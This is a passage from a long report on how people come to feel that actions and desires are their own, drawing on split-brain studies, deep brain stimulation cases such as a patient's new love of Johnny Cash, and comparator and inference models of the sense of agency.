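A guessing game provides some of the support for the fourth premise. George Wolford of Dartmouth had people predict whether a light would appear at the top or the bottom of a screen. It appeared at the top 80% of the time, in random order. The best strategy is to say "top" every time, which is right on 80% of trials. People look for a pattern instead, and Gazzaniga reports that they are right only 68% of the time. Someone who said "top" on a random 80% of trials would get the same score, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In split-brain patients, the right half of the brain settled on "top", as rats do, while the left half kept looking for a pattern and always had a theory when asked for one.

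The guessing game is useful because it does not depend entirely on speech. Only the left half could talk about the shovel, so the shovel test cannot show whether the right half would have invented a reason just as readily. The guessing game does suggest a real difference between the halves, but looking for patterns in lights is not the same as explaining one's own actions. P.S. could have provided a more direct test, because his right half could spell. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga could have asked it why the right hand had chosen the chicken, but they asked about his name, his favourite people, his mood and the job he would like. His right half spelled "automobile race" for the job, while he said aloud that he would be a draftsman. Psychologists have also found false self-explanations in healthy people, and those are better evidence for the general claim than more split-brain cases would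 be.

### Hands that patients disown

Unlike P.S., some patients with a damaged corpus callosum do not invent reasons for actions they didn't intend. One hand, usually the left, does something purposeful that the patient is trying not to do. Neurologists call this an anarchic or alien hand. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* gives the example of a patient who knows which garment to put on while one hand reaches for a different one. The patient does not decide that the other garment was a better idea. According to the review, patients treat the limb as misbehaving and do not report that another personality has taken control.

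The patient disowned the act, much like the men in Sydney who said that their "hand wanted to move", and the interpreter theory has trouble explaining this. If the left half of the brain explained whatever the right half did, the patient could easily have invented a reason for the second garment. If "my hand is misbehaving" is itself a good interpretation, as a defender can argue, then the theory predicts only that patients will say something about what they did, not whether they will claim the act or reject it.

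LeDoux and Gazzaniga's original explanation for the invented reasons has the same gap. According to LeDoux, Michel and Lau, it drew on the psychologist Leon Festinger's idea of cognitive dissonance. A mismatch between what a person expects and what happens is unpleasant, so the person tries to reduce it. On this account, P.S. noticed his body doing something he had not started, and inventing a reason relieved the discomfort. But blaming the hand would have relieved it too. P.S. also seems to have been untroubled by these episodes, which could mean either that the explanations worked or that he never felt much discomfort.

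The two groups may differ in whether the patient was trying to do something else at the time. The patient with the garment had a plan, and the hand went against it. The Sydney men also fit this pattern, since the researchers had told them not to grab. P.S., however, had been asked to point at pictures when his left hand pointed at one, and he had no intention to stay seated when he stood up. In each of his cases, the act did not conflict with the intentions of the speaking half of his brain, so nothing marked it as foreign.

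A conflicting intention may be enough to make a patient disown an act, but it isn't necessary, because Penfield's patients disowned their hand movements even though they weren't trying to keep their hands still. They knew that a surgeon was stimulating them, and a twitch has no obvious purpose that they could have adopted as their own.

There are other differences between P.S. and a patient with an anarchic hand. It is easier to blame a hand for moving than to blame your whole body for standing up. A patient whose hand interferes every morning has had time to learn this, while each odd action was new to P.S. And patients complain about anarchic hands in daily life, where nobody has asked them "Why did you do that?"

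An experiment could separate some of these possible causes. On some trials, the researcher would ask a patient like P.S. to keep his left hand flat on the table, flash "point" to the right half of his brain, and then ask "What just happened?" On other trials, the researcher would give no instruction about the hand. If the patient disowned the movement only when he had been trying to keep still, conflict would be the likely cause. If he explained the movement with or without the instruction, the lab setting or the novelty of the movement would matter more.

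Open conflict between the two halves may also be uncommon. Levy (1970), an earlier thesis from the same institute, found that the left half tended to dominate control of the body and often blocked the right half's answers in tests of the right half's language. If the left half can usually stop actions it opposes, most of the actions the right half completes will be ones the left half did not object to, which are the easiest for a patient to claim as their own.

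### Whether the mind is divided at all

So far, this report has described the two halves of P.S.'s brain almost as two people, one who saw snow and one who talked about chickens, as Gazzaniga and many others do. The argument for this view is that patients can respond to either picture but cannot combine the two. If two different words appear, one on each side, a patient has to guess whether they match. The philosophy blog post *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* compares this to emailing a company's customer service. If the replies showed no sign that anyone had read all the messages together, you would start to suspect that different agents were answering.

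In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues disputed this. They reported patients with a completely cut corpus callosum who could respond to things on either side of the screen with either hand, and argued that these patients' perception was split but each was still one person. The review *Split-Brain* similarly reports that how well patients do depends heavily on which side a picture is on, but much less, or not at all, on whether they answer with the left hand, the right hand or in words. On the classic account, how they answer should matter a great deal, because the left hand should do best with pictures on the left and speech should fail with them.

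Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied that cross-cueing could produce this appearance of unity. Bekir and colleagues, including both of them, then looked for it in three new patients with complete cuts. The clearest results come from touch. The experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same spot on that hand or the corresponding spot on the other.

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
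|---|---|---|---|
| NR | Completely cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Completely cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Completely cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

TJ's scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that the body responds as a unit. She located touches perfectly when responding with the touched hand, but did no better than chance when responding with the other hand. When the experimenters put an object in her left hand and asked her to name it, she said that she felt nothing there. The other two patients had too few trials to show much. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, which Bekir and colleagues count as a failure because the result narrowly missed statistical significance. With only five trials, even a patient who could name most objects would often fall short of significance.

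Their visual test does not really address Pinto's claim. The patients had to say aloud how many fingers the experimenter was holding up, and two of them did badly when the fingers were on the left. But Pinto's side also expects trouble with things on the left. The two sides disagree about whether the patients would have done better answering with the left hand than in speech, and this test used only spoken answers. The new study is good evidence that the classic disconnection exists and is severe in touch, but weaker evidence about whether vision and action are disconnected in the way Gazzaniga described.

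The reasons split-brain patients invent are false whether they have one mind or two, but the number of minds affects how much they get wrong. Suppose Pinto is right and P.S. was one person throughout. Then information about the snow guided his pointing but was not available when he explained it, and his explanation about the chicken shed is still false. If one person both stood up and said "I needed to stretch", he was right that the act was his and wrong only about the reason. If the right half of the brain had a mind of its own, the speaker was wrong about both, because the other mind made him stand.

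Pinto's later work supports part of the interpreter theory. In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), his group found that a split-brain patient did not automatically combine what he saw on the two sides of the point he was looking at, and was unaware of this failure, though he could still combine them deliberately. A person who doesn't notice that information is missing has no reason to say "I don't know", and will presumably explain himself using the information he has. This doesn't require a special mechanism for making up stories.

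The dispute continued in 2026 with *Hemispheric disparity theory*, which sets out three statements that cannot all be true: that each person has one mind produced by one integrated brain, that splitting the brain produces two separate conscious experiences, and that split-brain patients report a largely unified experience. Sperry rejected the third. *Hemispheric disparity theory* rejects the first and holds that the mind only appears unified, with or without a corpus callosum. But much of the evidence for unity is what patients say about themselves. If Gazzaniga is right that the speaking half smooths over whatever it cannot explain, a patient would say he felt like one person even if he was not.

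## Wants that change under long-term stimulation

A stimulated movement or laugh usually ends within seconds, but deep brain stimulation goes on for years. A surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain and runs wires under the skin to a battery-powered stimulator below the collarbone, which sends pulses while the patient goes about daily life. Doctors use it for Parkinson's disease, a degenerative illness that causes stiffness, slowness and tremor. They also use it for some people with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which intrusive thoughts drive a person to spend hours on acts such as washing or checking.

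Some of these patients come to want different things. Their cases resemble an implanted goal, such as one that training gives a language model, more closely than a twitching hand does. A twitch ends before the patient can do anything about it, and even the will to persevere that Parvizi evoked came in short episodes while a doctor asked questions. A lasting want affects many decisions, and the patient can build habits around it, notice that it is new and decide whether to keep it. The match is still imperfect, because these patients chose the operation, and those with OCD chose it to think and feel differently.

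### A new taste in music

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes "Mr. B.", who came to an Amsterdam hospital at 59 after 46 years of OCD. Surgeons implanted electrodes on both sides of his brain in the nucleus accumbens, a small structure involved in reward. Within six months, with behavioural therapy added, his score on the standard OCD scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild).

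Music had never mattered much to the patient, and for decades he had liked the Rolling Stones best. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio and found it deeply moving. He bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years played almost nothing else, without tiring of it. But when the stimulators ran down or switched off by accident, he ignored Cash and returned to his old favourites.

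This reversal is the best evidence that the stimulation kept the taste going. The evidence would be stronger if Mantione and colleagues had reported how often the reversal happened, or had switched off Mr. B.'s stimulators without telling him. The taste appeared months after the stimulation began, and only once he had heard the song by chance, so the current did not produce it the way Delgado's current closed a fist. Mantione and colleagues suggest a less direct route. Mr. B. had become so confident that he called himself "Mr. B. II", and the songs made him feel like the hero of a film. If he liked Cash because the music suited his new mood, the music would lose its appeal when a flat battery brought the anxiety back. The stimulation would still be the cause, but he would also be right to say that he liked the songs because they fit how he felt.

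The same man appears as Adrian in *Becoming more oneself?* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017), a study based on interviews with 18 OCD patients about whether stimulation had changed them as people. He recalled that a few minutes after the stimulator came on, somebody asked whether he had noticed that he was completely different. He hadn't noticed until he thought about it. Later he came to believe that he was turning into the "natural Adrian", the man he would have been if he had not developed OCD at 13. He had caught himself doing things his father used to do, and thought they might be genetic.

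His wife was glad the compulsions had gone but felt he was not the man she had married. She said he talked to strangers in shops and did not notice when he was annoying people. The couple tried other settings, but the compulsions came straight back.

She had probably never known him without OCD, so she could not say who he would have become. She was better placed than he was to judge whether he was missing other people's signals. His own evidence is weak, since a man who looks for similarities to his father in his new habits will probably find some. But he knew about the stimulator, so he was not inventing a reason out of ignorance, as the split-brain patient P.S. did with the chicken shed. His explanation was about who he had been all along, which cannot be confirmed or refuted from records of the stimulation.

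### Becoming more oneself

Thirteen of the 18 patients said they had become more themselves, four said they had not changed, and one woman felt less herself overall. The answers depended heavily on how patients understood the question. When the interviewer asked whether they had changed as a person, one might say "totally" and another "not at all", and both would mean that they were now the person they had been underneath the illness. A patient whom de Haan and colleagues call Lea said that the compulsions used to be in front, with Lea somewhere behind them, and that now she was a bit in charge of herself again.

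De Haan and colleagues picked people for the variety of their experiences, and therapists sometimes recommended patients who were good at putting things into words, so 13 out of 18 can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The patients had also had behavioural therapy, and 11 of them were responding well to treatment when they were interviewed. People who are relieved of decades of compulsions may go to parties and take up old interests again, whatever brought the relief. Expectation may also play a part. In a trial in severe depression cited by De Haan and colleagues, 3 of 15 patients improved after 16 weeks of real stimulation and 2 of 14 improved after sham stimulation.

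Twelve of the 18 had wondered for themselves how to tell a side effect from a return to their real self. Nine compared their present behaviour with how they had been before the OCD, which is a sensible test but hard to apply when the illness began in childhood. One man had better evidence from his sister, who was six years older, remembered him from before the OCD, and was not receiving brain stimulation herself. After a few birthday parties, she told him that she could see the cheerful, mischievous boy again.

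*Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (2023) reports similar statements from patients and their carers, and concludes that the term "personality change" is misleading because the treatment lets the self emerge. That may be true of these patients, but it would be a mistake to make it a general rule, because then no change after successful treatment could count as foreign.

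### How many patients feel changed

The most quoted figure on the other side comes from a study of patients with Parkinson's disease. Schüpbach and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, interviewed 29 patients before and 18 to 24 months after they began stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a structure that helps control movement. Their movement improved markedly, but 19 of the 29 felt strange and unfamiliar to themselves. One said, "I don't feel like myself anymore." Of 24 couples, 17 were in conflict.

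De Haan and colleagues also discuss a study by Lewis and colleagues, who asked Parkinson's patients and their caregivers whether stimulation had changed the patient's personality. Their answers differed a great deal.

| Study | Patients | Report | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schüpbach and colleagues | 29 with Parkinson's | Felt strange to themselves | 19 (66%) |
| Lewis and colleagues | 27 with Parkinson's | Said their personality had changed | 6 (22%) |
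| Lewis and colleagues | Caregivers of those patients | Said the patient's personality had changed | 10 (43.5%) |
| de Haan and colleagues | 18 with OCD | Felt less themselves overall | 1 (6%) |

Much of the spread probably comes from the questions researchers asked. Lewis and colleagues asked for a yes or no, and de Haan and colleagues point out that a patient who felt "more myself" could well have answered no. A feeling of strangeness also may not concern wants. Some of Schüpbach's patients were apathetic, and many were at first afraid to trust a body that worked again. People with Parkinson's had also wanted surgery to improve their movement, not to change their mood. Even so, feeling strange is far from universal among them. *The Lived Experiences of Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* describes interviews with ten patients, in which most of the men said that relief from their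 symptoms made them feel like themselves again.

Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, argued that ethicists had concluded far too much from evidence like this. They reviewed more than 1,535 articles and found a growing number of theoretical papers on how stimulation alters personality, identity and the self, but few first-hand studies to support them. They worried that such claims would frighten patients into refusing a treatment that could help them. Gilbert had taken reports of these changes seriously himself. In *I Miss Being Me*, he and other colleagues interviewed 17 Parkinson's patients about feeling estranged from themselves after surgery, and linked this feeling to how alienated their illness had already made them feel.

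The critique drew several replies. Bluhm and Cabrera objected that the search terms had left out relevant work, and that randomised trials are bad at catching rare side effects. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, thought that comparing the same patient under different conditions might give better evidence of cause. Mr. B.'s flat batteries provided a rough, accidental version of that comparison. Another group, including de Haan, complained that Gilbert's team had lumped together personality, identity, agency, autonomy, authenticity and the self. This complaint seems right, because a man who develops a liking for Johnny Cash's music has little in common with a man who feels like a stranger in his own body, and a single rate covering both would be hard to interpret.

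Kubu, Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, stress that Parkinson's disease itself alters mood, motivation and personality. Patients have often changed before they have surgery, so a difference afterwards may be a partial return to an earlier state, or the disease getting worse.

Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, asked 17 stimulated patients, 15 patients with a pump that feeds a Parkinson's drug into the gut, and a close relative of each to look back and say how the patient had changed. Twelve of the stimulated patients said they had become less outgoing. Ten of the pump patients said they had become less conscientious, and 11 of the relatives in that group said the same about the patient. Because patients without electrodes also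 often reported changes, stimulation cannot be responsible for all the changes people report.

The figures probably exaggerate both groups' changes. Patients marked each of 44 characteristics as increased, decreased or the same, and Scharfenort and colleagues counted a trait as changed whenever its total was not zero, so one answer out of the eight on extraversion was enough. Patients who had stimulation were also looking back over a median of four years. The disagreement between patients and relatives is more telling. Eight of the 17 patients thought they had become more agreeable, while seven of the relatives thought the patient had become less agreeable.

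Relatives sometimes notice changes that patients miss. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Pham and colleagues (2015) tested 40 patients three months after surgery. Relatives said the patients had become more likely to act without thinking ahead, but the patients rated themselves as unchanged on this. Patients who haven't noticed a change won't disown it or wonder where it came from, so interviews with patients alone will tend to undercount such changes.

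Reviewers now mostly downplay the risk. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (2025) describes shifts in personality or identity as unusual and typically mild and temporary. That is probably right about wholesale transformations, but a new passion for one singer would hardly count as one. The evidence has not grown much. Another review, *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025), covered 77 papers, of which 65 were opinion pieces or literature reviews, ten were interview studies and two had original quantitative data.

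### Wishes that patients rejected

The woman in Amsterdam who felt less herself overall was in her early thirties. She put the change down mainly to a short temper, and a therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that it was new. Her sexual desire had also suddenly increased, from being fine with sex once a fortnight to wanting it all the time. "That really wasn't me," she said. It had felt as if the desire belonged to somebody standing next to her. She raised it with her therapist, they changed the settings, and she felt like herself again.

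Her description resembles that of the Sydney patients who said that a hand wanted to move, but she had no body part to attribute the desire to. She felt desire for her own partner and still attributed it to someone else. Her words come from a later interview, though she evidently objected at the time, since she asked for help. Other patients in the same study saw a stronger libido as a return to normal. Stimulating the same structure can therefore produce a desire that one person disowns and another is glad to have back. Which reaction they have may depend on what they remember of their earlier desires.

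Mania is harder to interpret, because a manic patient's judgement may have changed along with his wishes. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (2024) lists mania and hypersexuality among the more common psychiatric problems. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (2026) discusses a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's whose stimulation brought on a mania that drugs could not control. His doctors did not consider him able to give consent while the device was on. The philosopher Kraemer suggested that he might have chosen to keep it on because he felt authentic in that state. The 2026 paper calls this speculative, because it rests on her reading of the case and not on anything he said. He would also have had a simpler reason to keep the device on, since turning it off would bring back his Parkinson's symptoms.

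*Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble* (Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen, 2020), a reply to critics, summarises the cases of ten Parkinson's patients. All ten developed psychiatric or behavioural symptoms that eased when doctors adjusted the stimulation or moved an electrode. In interviews, patients and their caregivers said the stimulation had brought back a younger, livelier self that the disease had taken away. None thought the patient's identity had changed, but some felt that the stimulation had overridden their control, especially when the results had been bad.

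Urges with bad results may feel foreign from the start because they clash with a person's other wishes. But it is also easier to blame a device for an act one regrets, and interviews held afterwards can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking patients during the episode, and again after the settings had changed, would help. Patients' answers may change over time, since de Haan and colleagues mention some who later rejected a manic state as "unrealistically good".

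Ethicists usually cite gambling as a clear case of harm. Baylis, who otherwise doubts that stimulation threatens identity, makes an exception for it because it can undermine a person's control over her own life. But a diagnosis of compulsive gambling does not establish that the gambler regarded the wish to bet as his own, or that stimulation caused it. Dopamine agonists, a class of Parkinson's drugs, can also cause compulsive gambling and hypersexuality, and doctors often cut the dose after surgery. In the five patients of *Changes in sensor recorded activity patterns and neuropsychiatric symptoms* (2025), the average daily dose of these drugs fell from 212 to 80 milligrams, and the average score for impulsive and compulsive behaviour fell from 13.8 to 6.4. The averages are only an illustration, because scores varied widely among the five, but they show how an operation blamed for such urges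 might also relieve them.

### Standing by a want

People endorse a desire when they reflect on it and still want to have it. In a theory that goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, this endorsement makes the desire truly their own.

Endorsing a want is different from knowing what caused it. Mr. B. connected his taste in music with his stimulator, remarking that "it seems as if Johnny Cash goes together with DBS". He still played the records with great pleasure and considered the man who played them to be his natural self. The woman with the unwanted desire also knew about her stimulator, and she had its settings changed. Both had a good idea of what caused their want, but only Mr. B. endorsed it. His attitude isn't irrational, since plenty of people know they owe their taste in music to an older brother's record collection and like the music no less for it.

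People can also attribute a changed want to themselves without fully endorsing it. "Janet", another of de Haan's patients, had become blunter and less interested in other people, and had lost friends over it. She disliked the change and wondered whether it was still her, but she concluded that the new Janet was closer to who she really was, and that OCD had made her adapt too much to others.

Philosophers have long objected that if a desire is mine because I approve of it, something has to make the approval mine too, and so on without end. Stimulated patients face a more practical version of this problem, because stimulation may have altered the judgement they use to approve of their desires. De Haan and colleagues compare this to drunkenness, which rarely looks like a problem to the person who is drunk.

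One could test whether Mr. B.'s endorsement of his love for Johnny Cash depended on the stimulation by asking him about it while the stimulator's batteries were flat. If he missed the pleasure and wanted it back, his endorsement would not depend on the current. If he didn't care, the endorsement might be another effect of the stimulation. Mantione and colleagues do not report asking him. Even his answer with the stimulator off would not be neutral, because his anxiety and compulsions would have just returned.

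## What decides whether an action feels like one's own

Mr. B. and Penfield's patients all knew that a current was acting on their brains, but Mr. B. regarded his new taste in music as his own, while Penfield's patients disowned the movements of their hands. To explain why some actions feel like one's own and others don't, psychologists have mostly looked at either how the brain controls movement or how people reason about causes.

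### The comparator account

On the comparator account, an action feels like your own when it feels the way your brain predicted. *The Brain in (Willed) Action* describes roughly these steps:

1. A person has a goal, such as raising an arm.
2. The brain works out a motor command that should achieve it from the arm's present position.
3. The command goes to the muscles, and the brain uses a copy of it to predict what the movement will feel like.
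4. Signals from the muscles, joints, skin and eyes show what actually happened.
5. The brain compares these signals with the prediction.

The comparison can be written as a subtraction:

mismatch = actual sensation − predicted sensation

If a sensation closely matches what the person's brain predicted, the person's own command explains the sensation. If the mismatch is large, something else probably contributed. *An improvement in perception of self-generated tactile stimuli following theta-burst stimulation* adds that subtracting the predicted part of a sensation may make outside events stand out, which fits the finding that a touch feels weaker when people produce it themselves.

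In this invented example, a woman's elbow may bend by 30 degrees, and she treats any mismatch under 5 degrees as normal error.

| What happens | Actual | Predicted | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| She decides to bend her arm | 29 | 30 | −1 |
| A current in her motor cortex bends it | 30 | 0 | +30 |
| A current starts a prediction but no movement | 0 | 30 | −30 |

She should regard the willed movement as hers and disown the evoked one, as Penfield's patients did. The last row resembles the French patient who said "I moved my mouth" when he had not. The subtraction gives a large mismatch there too, so he ought to have noticed that his mouth was still. Desmurget had to suppose that the comparison failed in his case.

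The zero in the second row depends on where the brain copies the command. If the brain copied the motor cortex's output, stimulating the motor cortex would produce a prediction along with the movement. The mismatch between them would be near zero, and Penfield's patients would have thought they had moved their own hands.

Some evidence suggests that the copy comes from an earlier stage. *Mere Expectation to Move Causes Attenuation of Sensory Signals* reports that when researchers delayed the output of the motor cortex, people's sensations were still dulled at the moment they had intended to move. *Modulation of Motor Awareness* describes a similar result by Haggard and Magno, in which a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex delayed people's hand movements but hardly changed when they felt they had moved.

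Another result is harder to reconcile with an early copy. In *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, pulses over the motor cortex made a limb seem to move even after researchers had blocked all nerve signals to and from it. The impression could not have come from the limb, so the pulses may have set off something like a prediction, either in the motor cortex or in areas connected to it. However, this impression of movement is different from a sense of having caused it.

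A mismatch also cannot identify the cause. A patient who tells the surgeon "You did that" cannot have learned that the surgeon was responsible from the mismatch alone. *A Predictive Processing Model of Perception and Action for Self-Other Distinction* notes that researchers questioned the comparator account early on because it could not explain how people attribute actions to others. A mismatch also does not always lead people to disown an action. Someone who throws a dart and unexpectedly misses the board does not suspect that somebody else threw it.

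Researchers have had little success in changing the sense of agency by stimulating the area where they think the comparison happens. A common candidate is the angular gyrus, part of the inferior parietal cortex. In *Neurostimulation and Sense of Agency*, Bonuomo, Perrotta and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat an earlier finding that a weak current through the scalp over the left angular gyrus reduces intentional binding, the timing effect from Haggard's key-press experiment. They found no change in 15 volunteers. The small sample and indirect measure of agency make this only weak evidence against the angular gyrus as the site of the comparison.

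### The inference account

Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), argue that people infer their authorship much as they infer that one billiard ball set another rolling. They imagine somebody in a park who thinks that a particular branch is about to move, on a windless day, and then sees it move. If this kept happening, she would start to feel that she was moving the branch. Wegner and Wheatley think that people are in the same position with their own arms and legs, and that three cues produce the feeling of having willed an act:

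- **Priority.** The thought comes shortly before the act. Wegner and Wheatley guess that a few seconds works best.
- **Consistency.** The thought fits the act.
- **Exclusivity.** The person sees no rival cause.

They tested priority with 51 students. Each student sat opposite a confederate of the experimenters, and both rested their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 small objects and stopped every half minute or so, when music played. The student also heard words over headphones, supposedly as a distraction. On four trials, the confederate secretly steered the cursor to an object, such as a swan. The student heard the object's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. Students rated each stop on a scale from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

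Participants claimed more intention when they heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than when they heard it much earlier or just afterwards. When the confederate let them choose where to stop, they did not stop noticeably closer to objects they had just heard named, so hearing the word probably did not make them steer towards the object.

The experiment shows less than people often take from it. The confederate could not always force the planned stop, and only eight students had usable answers at all four timings. On average, students rated forced stops at 52, about the middle of the scale, but they rated stops they had been free to make themselves at only 56. Both players had their hands on the board, so a student who claimed half the credit for a joint stop was not badly mistaken. Many students also said they had been looking for the object they had heard named, and stopping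 on an object they were looking for gave them a reasonable basis for claiming some intention.

In Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman's *Vicarious Agency* (2004), each participant stood before a mirror with their arms hidden under a smock, while a helper behind them reached forward so that the helper's arms appeared in place of their own. The helper then followed recorded instructions such as "wave hello with your right hand". Participants who heard the instructions rated their control over the arms at 3.00 on average on a seven-point scale, against 2.05 for those who heard nothing. This difference is hard to explain with a motor command, since participants were keeping their arms still. Having a thought of the movement at the right time made it feel somewhat more like their own, but did not convince them that it was, since 3.00 is below the middle of the scale.

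People can also disown their own actions when they believe something else is causing them. Wegner and Wheatley describe an experiment by Wegner and Fuller in which students tried to detect another person's tiny finger movements and press "yes" or "no" on that person's behalf. The other person heard no questions, so the answers came entirely from the students. The students answered 87% of easy questions correctly, but gave the other person 37% of the credit for the answers.

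Patients also know that an action or urge could come from the stimulation rather than from themselves, which may be why one patient at Stanford reported an urge to urinate during a sham trial.

Wegner and Wheatley go well beyond these results when they conclude that conscious thoughts never cause actions directly. People sometimes misjudge who stopped a cursor, but this does not show that their intentions have no effect when they make a cup of tea. Bonicalzi and Haggard also consider the evidence too weak to prove that self-attribution is entirely inference. They point to patients who feel an urge while the limb stays still, which suggests that people can experience an intention without having an outcome to explain. This counts against the idea that people construct their intentions after the act. It counts less strongly against Wegner and Wheatley, who think that the thought normally comes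 first and that people infer only its connection with the act.

Nahmias (2002) objects that Wegner cannot treat conscious will as an illusion and still give it an important place in our moral lives. The objection may be right, but people could use the three cues whether or not their intentions cause anything.

### Reasons that healthy people get wrong

The inference account draws on *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson proposed that people explain their own behaviour largely with general theories about what causes what. In their best-known example, shoppers said which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people strongly favoured the one furthest to the right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and almost all rejected that explanation when the researchers suggested it.

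Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. Volunteers looked at two photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. The volunteers noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice, sometimes by mentioning a feature, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

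These volunteers had healthy brains with an intact corpus callosum, so confabulation requires neither surgery nor electrical stimulation. Their explanations may still have been partly true. A volunteer who says "I like her earrings" may well like them, just as AK may really have found her surgeons funny, but the volunteer is wrong that the earrings explain her choice.

Choice blindness also suggests that the comparator account may have limited scope. The face in the volunteer's hand did not match the one she had chosen, and usually she did not notice. The account was designed for bodily movements, where the brain makes a prediction each time, and perhaps the brain makes no such prediction about photographs. If so, the account will not explain how people come to feel that a preference or a goal is their own.

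### Weighing the cues by reliability

Many researchers now think that people use both kinds of evidence. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* describes an experiment in which a key press sometimes produced a tone. When a tone was likely, so that people could predict it, their judgements of when they had pressed the key shifted towards it even on trials where it never came. When a tone was unlikely, the shift appeared only if the tone sounded. According to *The experience of agency*, the brain weights each cue by how reliable it is in the situation.

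*Sense of agency in health and disease* expresses this with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. If A stands for "I did it", *m* for the evidence from the motor system and *b* for the felt position of the body, then

P(A | *m*, *b*) = P(*m* | A) × P(*b* | A) × P(A) ÷ P(*m*, *b*)

P(A) is how likely the person thought it was, before this evidence, that she was the cause. The other terms on the top line are the probabilities of each piece of evidence if she was. An unreliable cue is about equally likely whether or not she was the cause, so it barely changes her belief.

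To take invented numbers, a stimulated patient at home might start with odds of 9 to 1 that any movement of her body is her own. A sudden jerk feels badly wrong, and is perhaps 30 times more likely if she did not cause it. Her odds fall to 0.3 to 1, or a 23% chance that the movement was her own. A slow turn of the head feels only slightly unusual, and is perhaps twice as likely if she did not cause it, so her odds fall only to 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance.

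In hospital, she knows about the electrodes and might start from even odds that a movement is her own. The chance that the jerk was hers is then 3%, which is 20 percentage points lower than if she didn't know about them, and the chance that the head turn was hers is 33%, which is 49 points lower. Knowing about the electrodes changes her estimate more when her body gives her less evidence. *A Predictive Processing Model of Perception and Action for Self-Other Distinction* cites an experiment by Moore and colleagues in which prior beliefs also had more influence when people lacked predictive cues.

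The weakness of this view is that it can explain nearly any result if researchers choose the weights after seeing the results. For example, *How aging shapes our sense of agency* found that older adults were less sensitive to outside cues, and suggests that they trust their senses less because ageing makes the senses less reliable. This explanation is plausible, but a stronger test would first measure how reliable each person's senses are and then use that to predict their answers.

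### Movements that match or contradict a command

It is normally almost impossible to change what a movement feels like without also changing the brain's command to move. Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, did this with a man whose spinal cord injury had paralysed his hands. He had 96 electrodes in the hand area of his left motor cortex. A computer used their signals to identify which movement he was attempting (opening or closing his hand, or bending or straightening his thumb), and a sleeve of electrodes on his forearm then stimulated his muscles to produce it.

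A screen hid the participant's real hand and showed a virtual one in its place. The experimenters could make either hand perform the movement he had attempted or the opposite one. He could still feel enough to recognise what his real hand was doing. After each trial he said whether he had generated the movement. When the experimenters varied only what he saw, he said yes on 93.8% of trials that matched his attempt and 5.2% of trials that contradicted it. When they varied only what he felt, the figures were 97.5% and 8.8%. They then varied both.

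| What he felt | What he saw | Trials on which he said he generated the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | 100% |
| Match | Opposite | 68.9% |
| Opposite | Match | 52.2% |
| Opposite | Opposite | 7.6% |

What he felt mattered somewhat more than what he saw. This fits the weighting view, though nobody had measured beforehand which sense was more reliable for him.

His attempt triggered the movement on every one of these trials. Yet when he tried to open his hand and it closed, he denied generating the movement. When the movement matched his attempt, he said he had generated it, although he had used the system for years and knew that electrodes on his arm were working his muscles. His answers therefore depended much more on whether the movement matched his attempt than on what caused it. He may have taken the question to mean "Did it do what you wanted?", which would make this pattern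 less surprising.

Other interface studies had similar results. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, found that people felt less agency when the feedback contradicted their decoded brain activity. *Mine Works Better* cites experiments in which people felt in control of a device that was not responding to them.

Both main accounts predict a sense of agency when there is a match, between sensation and prediction on the comparator account and between act and thought on the inference account. The trials in which sight and touch disagreed are more informative, because the man's answers varied even when the feedback was the same. Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, reanalysed these trials, looking at activity in his motor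 cortex before the hand moved. They found a rhythm of about eight cycles per second. He was more likely to say yes if the rhythm was near one point in its cycle about 250 milliseconds before the movement, and more likely to say no if it was near the opposite point.

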